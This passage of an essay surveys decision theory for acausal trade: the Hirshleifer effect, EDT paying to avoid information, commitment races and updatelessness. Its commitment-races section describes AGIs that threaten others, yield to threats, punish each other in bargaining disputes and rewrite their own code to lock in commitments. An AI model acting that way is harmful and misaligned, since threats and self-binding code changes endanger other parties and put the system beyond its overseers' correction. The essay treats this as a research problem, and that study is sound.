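
The wager also bears on a disagreement in the comments on Davidson's dialogue about how sure anyone can be that acausal trade happens. The commenter who objected to the dialogue's confident title pointed out that Davidson had been more cautious in formal writing, where he said that cooperation depends on agents' decision theories and their beliefs about correlation. Davidson would defer to people who had thought about the subject for longer. The commenter wouldn't defer much, because people are bad at finding flaws in philosophical ideas they like, and cited Objectivism and Communism as examples. Davidson could imagine that the risk of threats might deter most civilisations from acausal trade, but found it hard to believe that none would take part.

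Hedging doesn't require much confidence in EDT, so altruistic agents who think CDT is probably right might still trade. This makes potential partners more common than convinced EDT agents, but only if many agents accept the case for hedging.

Whether the remaining disagreement matters depends on the other conditions for a trade. With the copy dilemma's payoffs, giving is worthwhile if the partner has more than a 10% chance of reciprocating. Suppose one agent is 90% sure that acausal trade happens and another is 15% sure. If the other conditions were certain to be met, both would give. But if they have only a 40% chance of being met, the confident agent puts the overall chance at 36% and gives, while the doubtful one puts it at 6% and doesn't.

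## When learning more destroys the trade

Good's theorem, that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, can fail when learning affects what a partner does. If news removes the partner's reason to help, both agents can end up worse off than if they had stayed ignorant.

### News that arrives before the deal

Suppose a coin toss decides which of two agents holds 100 units of resources, and the other holds nothing. Each agent's utility is the square root of what it ends up with. If they commit before the toss to split the resources equally, each gets a utility of √50, or about 7.07. If they learn the result first, the winner has no reason to share, because the loser can offer nothing in return. Each agent then has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, which averages 5. A guaranteed 25 units would also give a utility of 5, so each agent would give up as much as half of its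 50 units to avoid learning the result before they commit.

Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after an early example in Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). In a passage quoted in Still Titled's *social value of homo economicus* (2009), Hirshleifer asks how much a community of typical individuals should pay an outsider to tell them all which future will occur, and answers "NONE". The coin toss shows how this can be true, since the news creates no resources and prevents the agents from sharing a risk. The blog objects that Hirshleifer's answer defies common sense.

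One agent may still want to look in secret. If it backs out whenever it finds that it has won, while its partner shares as agreed, it averages 8.54 and its partner averages 3.54. The partner could get 5 by staying out of the deal, so it won't join if it expects the other agent to look.

The same thing can happen between universes. Suppose Alice wants diamonds and Bob wants widgets, and one of their universes has 100 units of resources while the other has none. If neither knows whose universe is rich, each can resolve to spend half of any resources they find on what the other wants. An EDT agent can treat its own resolution as evidence that its partner has made the same one. But once Alice sees that her universe is rich, she knows that Bob has nothing to spend on diamonds, so she has no reason to make widgets, even if their decisions are perfectly correlated. Most agents will notice how rich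 their surroundings are long before they think of acausal trade, and by then they can no longer make this deal.

A large population can restore some of the trade. If many universes are rich, and half of those belong to widget-lovers whose decisions match Alice's, she can still trade with them after looking around. If returns diminish separately within each universe, Alice gets √50 from the diamonds she makes at home and another √50 from those made in a rich widget-lover's universe, for a total of 14.1 instead of the 10 she would get without trade. This gain depends on diminishing returns, not on uncertainty about who is rich, so finding out who is rich doesn't remove it.

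Unreliable news does less damage than perfect news. If a report about whose universe is rich is right 90% of the time, Alice and Bob can still agree that whoever is reported to have the rich universe will get 90 units' worth of their good, and the other will get 10. Their average utility is then 6.32, compared with 5 with perfect news and 7.07 with none. But both must have the same report, and each must guess that the other has switched to this split.

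Early news can also be useful. *The Two Faces of Information* (2021) models an economy in which public information helps people prepare for shocks but makes it harder for them to insure one another. In the coin-toss example, sharing gives each agent a utility of 7.07. Without sharing, each agent has only a half chance of winning, so the winner would have to use the news to increase its 100 units to 200 for each agent's average utility to match that. With a smaller increase, both agents would be worse off on average than if they had shared.

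### Paying not to look

In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box. If the predictor is 99% reliable, an EDT agent expects $990,000 from taking only the opaque box and $11,000 from taking both.

If the second box is transparent too, the agent can see whether it contains $1,000,000. Leaving the $1,000 behind then gives the agent no further evidence about the contents, so it takes both boxes whether the second is full or empty. The predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the second box empty, so the agent's expected payoff is only about $11,000.

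Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays them $1. An EDT agent would pay the $1, and with the figures above it would pay up to $979,000, to avoid seeing the contents. A CDT agent would take both boxes whatever it knew, so it would pay nothing.

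An EDT trader has a similar reason not to look at what its partner does. In the copy dilemma, paying was worth 8.5 with a near-copy and refusing was worth 0.5. An agent that sees in a simulation what the near-copy does will refuse. If this refusal is as strong a sign as any other that the near-copy refuses too, the agent should give up as much as 8 to avoid seeing the result. With the same payoffs, perfect information about whether a partner reciprocates was never worth more than 0.9. A trader therefore has to learn how its partner makes decisions without learning what it decides, and a detailed simulation may reveal both.

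Many philosophers think an agent that pays for ignorance must be irrational. David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they don't think Newcomb's problem proves it, because functional decision theory also recommends taking one box, and its reason isn't to get good news. They also think paying not to look counts less against EDT than it might seem, because the agent knows its later self would make a choice it now regards as worse. It would rather bind its later self to take one box, but if it can't, keeping that self ignorant is worth a small fee.

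Their main case against EDT involves a prisoner called John. His captors toss a fair coin in private and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, they show him a red or green light. The light is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. When John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red regardless of the coin. The captors erase his memory after the first round, so he doesn't know which round he is in, but he is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red.

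If John pays, a red light is weaker evidence of tails, because he may be in the second round, seeing a light he rigged earlier. Isaacs and Levinstein calculate the effect in a version where the two lights differ in brightness, which avoids a dispute about how to treat identical experiences. After seeing red, John should think there is a 90% chance of torture if he doesn't pay and about an 87% chance if he does. Under EDT, he should therefore pay. Under CDT and functional decision theory, he should keep his money, since the captors torture those who pay just as often as those who don't.

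The philosopher Arif Ahmed would call a theory ostrich-like only if it recommended manipulating one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend this. Isaacs and Levinstein don't insist on calling EDT ostrich-like, but they think John's payment shows that it is flawed.

A trader that chooses not to look differs from John because its ignorance affects its later choice, and that choice affects its evidence about its partner. John's payment doesn't affect any decision that matters. His case still weakens the argument for acausal trade based on evidential decision theory, because that argument uses the same expected utility calculation. It doesn't weaken the argument based on functional decision theory, which doesn't tell him to pay.

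### When others know what one knows

Information can harm an agent even if the agent would use it well. The statistician David Blackwell proved that adding noise to an observation can't help an agent that faces no other players. In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) explain why noise can help when there are other players, for example when two firms make the same product.

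Suppose two firms sell the same good, the price is 120 minus the total number of units they make, and production costs nothing. If they choose simultaneously, each makes 40 units and earns 1,600. If the first firm knows that the second will see its decision before choosing, the first can make 60 units. The second firm's best response is to make 30, which earns it 900 and the first firm 1,800. The second firm would have preferred not to look, but it can't convincingly promise to ignore what it sees. Looking secretly would not have hurt it, because the first firm would still have made 40 units.

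Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost any game, some small change would give a player less information and a higher expected utility, unless there are limits on how the game can change. They also work out when a change can leave all the players less informed and better off.

Distant agents could face the same problem without observing each other. Suppose Bob predicts that Alice will simulate him and then choose her best response to his decision. Bob can settle on a large demand and expect her to accept it. It doesn't matter who acts earlier, because Alice has made her choice depend on Bob's.

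### Races to commit

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) worries about what agents will do to avoid Alice's position. He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore whether someone's bad behaviour created their options. Unless these agents have a reputation to protect, they will threaten anyone who might give in and will give in to credible threats themselves.

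Kokotajlo's main illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. Suppose each driver loses 10 points in a crash, 1 point by swerving while the other drives straight, and nothing by driving straight while the other swerves. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other does best to swerve, so each wants to be the first to give up control. Kokotajlo explains that "first" refers to the order in which agents learn and commit, not to time on a clock. If an agent commits before it learns about the other's commitment, the other's commitment can't influence its choice.

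All the agents would benefit if everyone thought carefully before committing, but each has an incentive to commit sooner. Being in separate universes doesn't remove this incentive. If others can model an agent's thoughts, they can tell whether its commitments are genuine and respond to them without ever meeting it.

Commitments that seem fair can lead to disaster. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each resolve to punish bullies, but one defines a fair deal by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of the highest utility it could get. Suppose they have 100 units to divide, and get nothing if they disagree. The first agent's utility equals its share, and the second's equals the square root of its share. The Nash solution gives the first agent 66.7 units and the second 33.3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them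 61.8 and 38.2. If each insists on the solution that favours it, together they demand 104.9 units, and both may punish the other for asking too much.

One objection is that such advanced minds would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo replies in *The Commitment Races problem* that they might commit before they were wise enough to do so. Another objection is that people seldom fight damaging battles over threats. He replies that an AI could change its code to bind itself much more firmly than a person can, and might have less reason to worry about its reputation. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but thinks the stakes justify more work on them.

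An agent might try to avoid the race by making its own commitment before it simulates others. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed this, but its author later found a potentially fatal flaw. He or she now claims only that the full proposal might keep a small overlap between two commitments, such as the extra 4.9 units above, from escalating. An agent could also make itself unpredictable by letting a random event decide, but a partner would then have little reason to trade with it.

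### Keeping to the policy that looked best beforehand

UDT seems to solve these problems because an updateless agent doesn't abandon a good policy when it learns something. If it finds itself in the rich universe, it still spends half its resources on its partner's good. If it sees $1,000,000 in the second box, it still leaves the $1,000, so a 99% reliable predictor will probably have filled the box. The second firm could adopt a policy of making 60 units if the first firm makes 60, which would reduce the price to zero. If the first firm can predict this, it does better by making 40.

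Counterfactual mugging, the coin toss in which an agent pays $100 on tails for the chance of $10,000 on heads, shows how this remedy can leave an agent worse off. An agent that sees tails loses $100 and knows it will never get the $10,000. The rich trader is in much the same position when it gives half its resources to a partner that has nothing.

An agent that can't bind itself may prefer what philosophers call sophisticated choice, which means predicting how it will want to act later and planning around that. It never breaks a plan, but it doesn't pay on tails, so it can't expect the $10,000 on heads. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, one participant points out that such an agent would still want to turn itself into one that pays, if it could before the toss. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* attributes the long disagreement between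 LessWrong writers and academic decision theorists to this question of commitment. An agent that never bound itself can agree that doing so would have been wise and still ask why it should pay now.

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) extends the example to make the loss harder to accept. After the agent pays, the predictor returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000 every week instead. The odds are the same each time, so a UDT agent keeps paying. By the hundredth week, it has lost $10,000 on a possibility it has known to be false for almost two years. The predictor can also use a digit of pi instead of a coin, and the agent then pays forever for the sake of a mathematically impossible world.

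### What updatelessness leaves unsolved

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto (2024) argues that agents face a tradeoff between using information and keeping the advantages of commitment. An agent that responds to what it learns can avoid a crash, but others may exploit its responses. Committing to ignore what it learns prevents this exploitation, but the agent may then keep acting on a mistake.

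Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn everything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that the hard part is deciding which future actions should depend on which facts. The agent has to decide this using the beliefs it starts with. If it learned all the facts first and then chose which ones to use, that choice would also depend on the facts, and others could exploit the dependence.

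In the game of Chicken, drivers' starting beliefs can lead them to crash. Suppose each driver loses 10 in a crash and 1 by swerving while the other drives straight. Each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has irrevocably committed to driving straight, and that otherwise the other will swerve if it predicts that it must. Committing to drive straight then has an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the loss of 1 from swerving. If both drivers reason this way, both commit and each loses 10. Each followed the policy that looked best beforehand, and neither can change it after learning that the other has done the same.

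Soto doubts that greater intelligence will necessarily solve this. Beating a human at Go gets easier as an AI becomes more capable, but beating a copy of itself doesn't. Smarter agents may find better ways both to cooperate and to take a little more for themselves, and Soto has seen no convincing argument that the first effect will outweigh the second.

A commenter suggested that agents should update on the results of their calculations but not on what they observe. They would always have a reason to think clearly and would still pay in the ordinary counterfactual mugging. They would refuse to pay when the predictor used a digit of pi, but the commenter expected such cases to be rare. Soto replied that calculation and observation may not be sharply distinct, and that other agents might still exploit those who updated on calculations.

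The proposal would protect some acausal deals more than others. Traders observe whose universe is rich, so an agent would still share after finding out. But they use simulation or proof to work out what a partner does, and an agent that updated on the answer could lose its reason to cooperate, just as an EDT agent does when it sees inside the box.

### Policies that stay open

Demski thinks an agent also needs some way to escape foolish starting beliefs. He imagines an agent that initially assigns a 50% chance to ending up in Lizard World, where lizards reward any agent whose policy is to act on what it has learned. If the reward is large enough, a UDT agent on Earth will refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging because its policy was chosen to earn that reward, even though it now knows the lizards don't exist. An agent needs to start with many possibilities in mind to learn which world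 it is in, and some of them may be as strange as this one.

Demski considers a rule that lets an agent be updateless for a while but requires it eventually to update on every fact. Such an agent would pay the weekly mugger at first and later stop. He doesn't fully endorse the rule, and he imagines a critic objecting that an agent that updates will want to turn itself into one that doesn't. Demski answered in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT agents would choose to remain UDT agents. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched some basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT. Demski also replied that the critic trusts the agent's starting beliefs too much. If people built a UDT agent and weren't sure which starting beliefs best represented their own, they would want it to investigate and change its starting beliefs.

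Demski also suggests treating the possible worlds as parties to a bargain, though he hasn't worked out the details. The world where the coin lands tails might accept one loss of $100 as part of a larger agreement, but not an endless series of such losses. Such a bargain might also keep Lizard World from controlling what the agent does on Earth.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), consider agents that later think of a possibility they had missed. A closed-minded agent keeps its original policy. An open-minded agent asks what probability it should have given the new possibility at the start, then follows the policy that would have looked best.

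Their example is a game of Chicken with the same costs as before. Alice faces a predictor that moves first, driving straight if it predicts that she will swerve and swerving if it predicts that she will drive straight. She therefore plans to drive straight whatever happens. But the predictor drives straight anyway, and Alice realises that it might be a "crazy" type that always does so. If she should have given this type a probability of p, her original policy has an expected cost of 10p, while a policy of swerving when she sees the predictor drive straight costs 1. She should therefore change her policy if p is more than 1/10.

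A normal predictor can exploit this. If it foresees that driving straight will make Alice think of the crazy type and swerve, it can drive straight. She then loses 1, although the predictor would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the policy that looks best by its improved beliefs and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer following that policy because a closed-minded Alice would certainly crash into a crazy predictor.

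They also give reasons why an open-minded agent might decide to become closed-minded. The agent might want to save computing power, or fear that future reflection would lead it to beliefs it doesn't now endorse. Other agents might also find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. This last reason could matter a great deal to distant traders, since a partner may be unwilling to trade with an agent if it can't predict how that agent will revise its policy.
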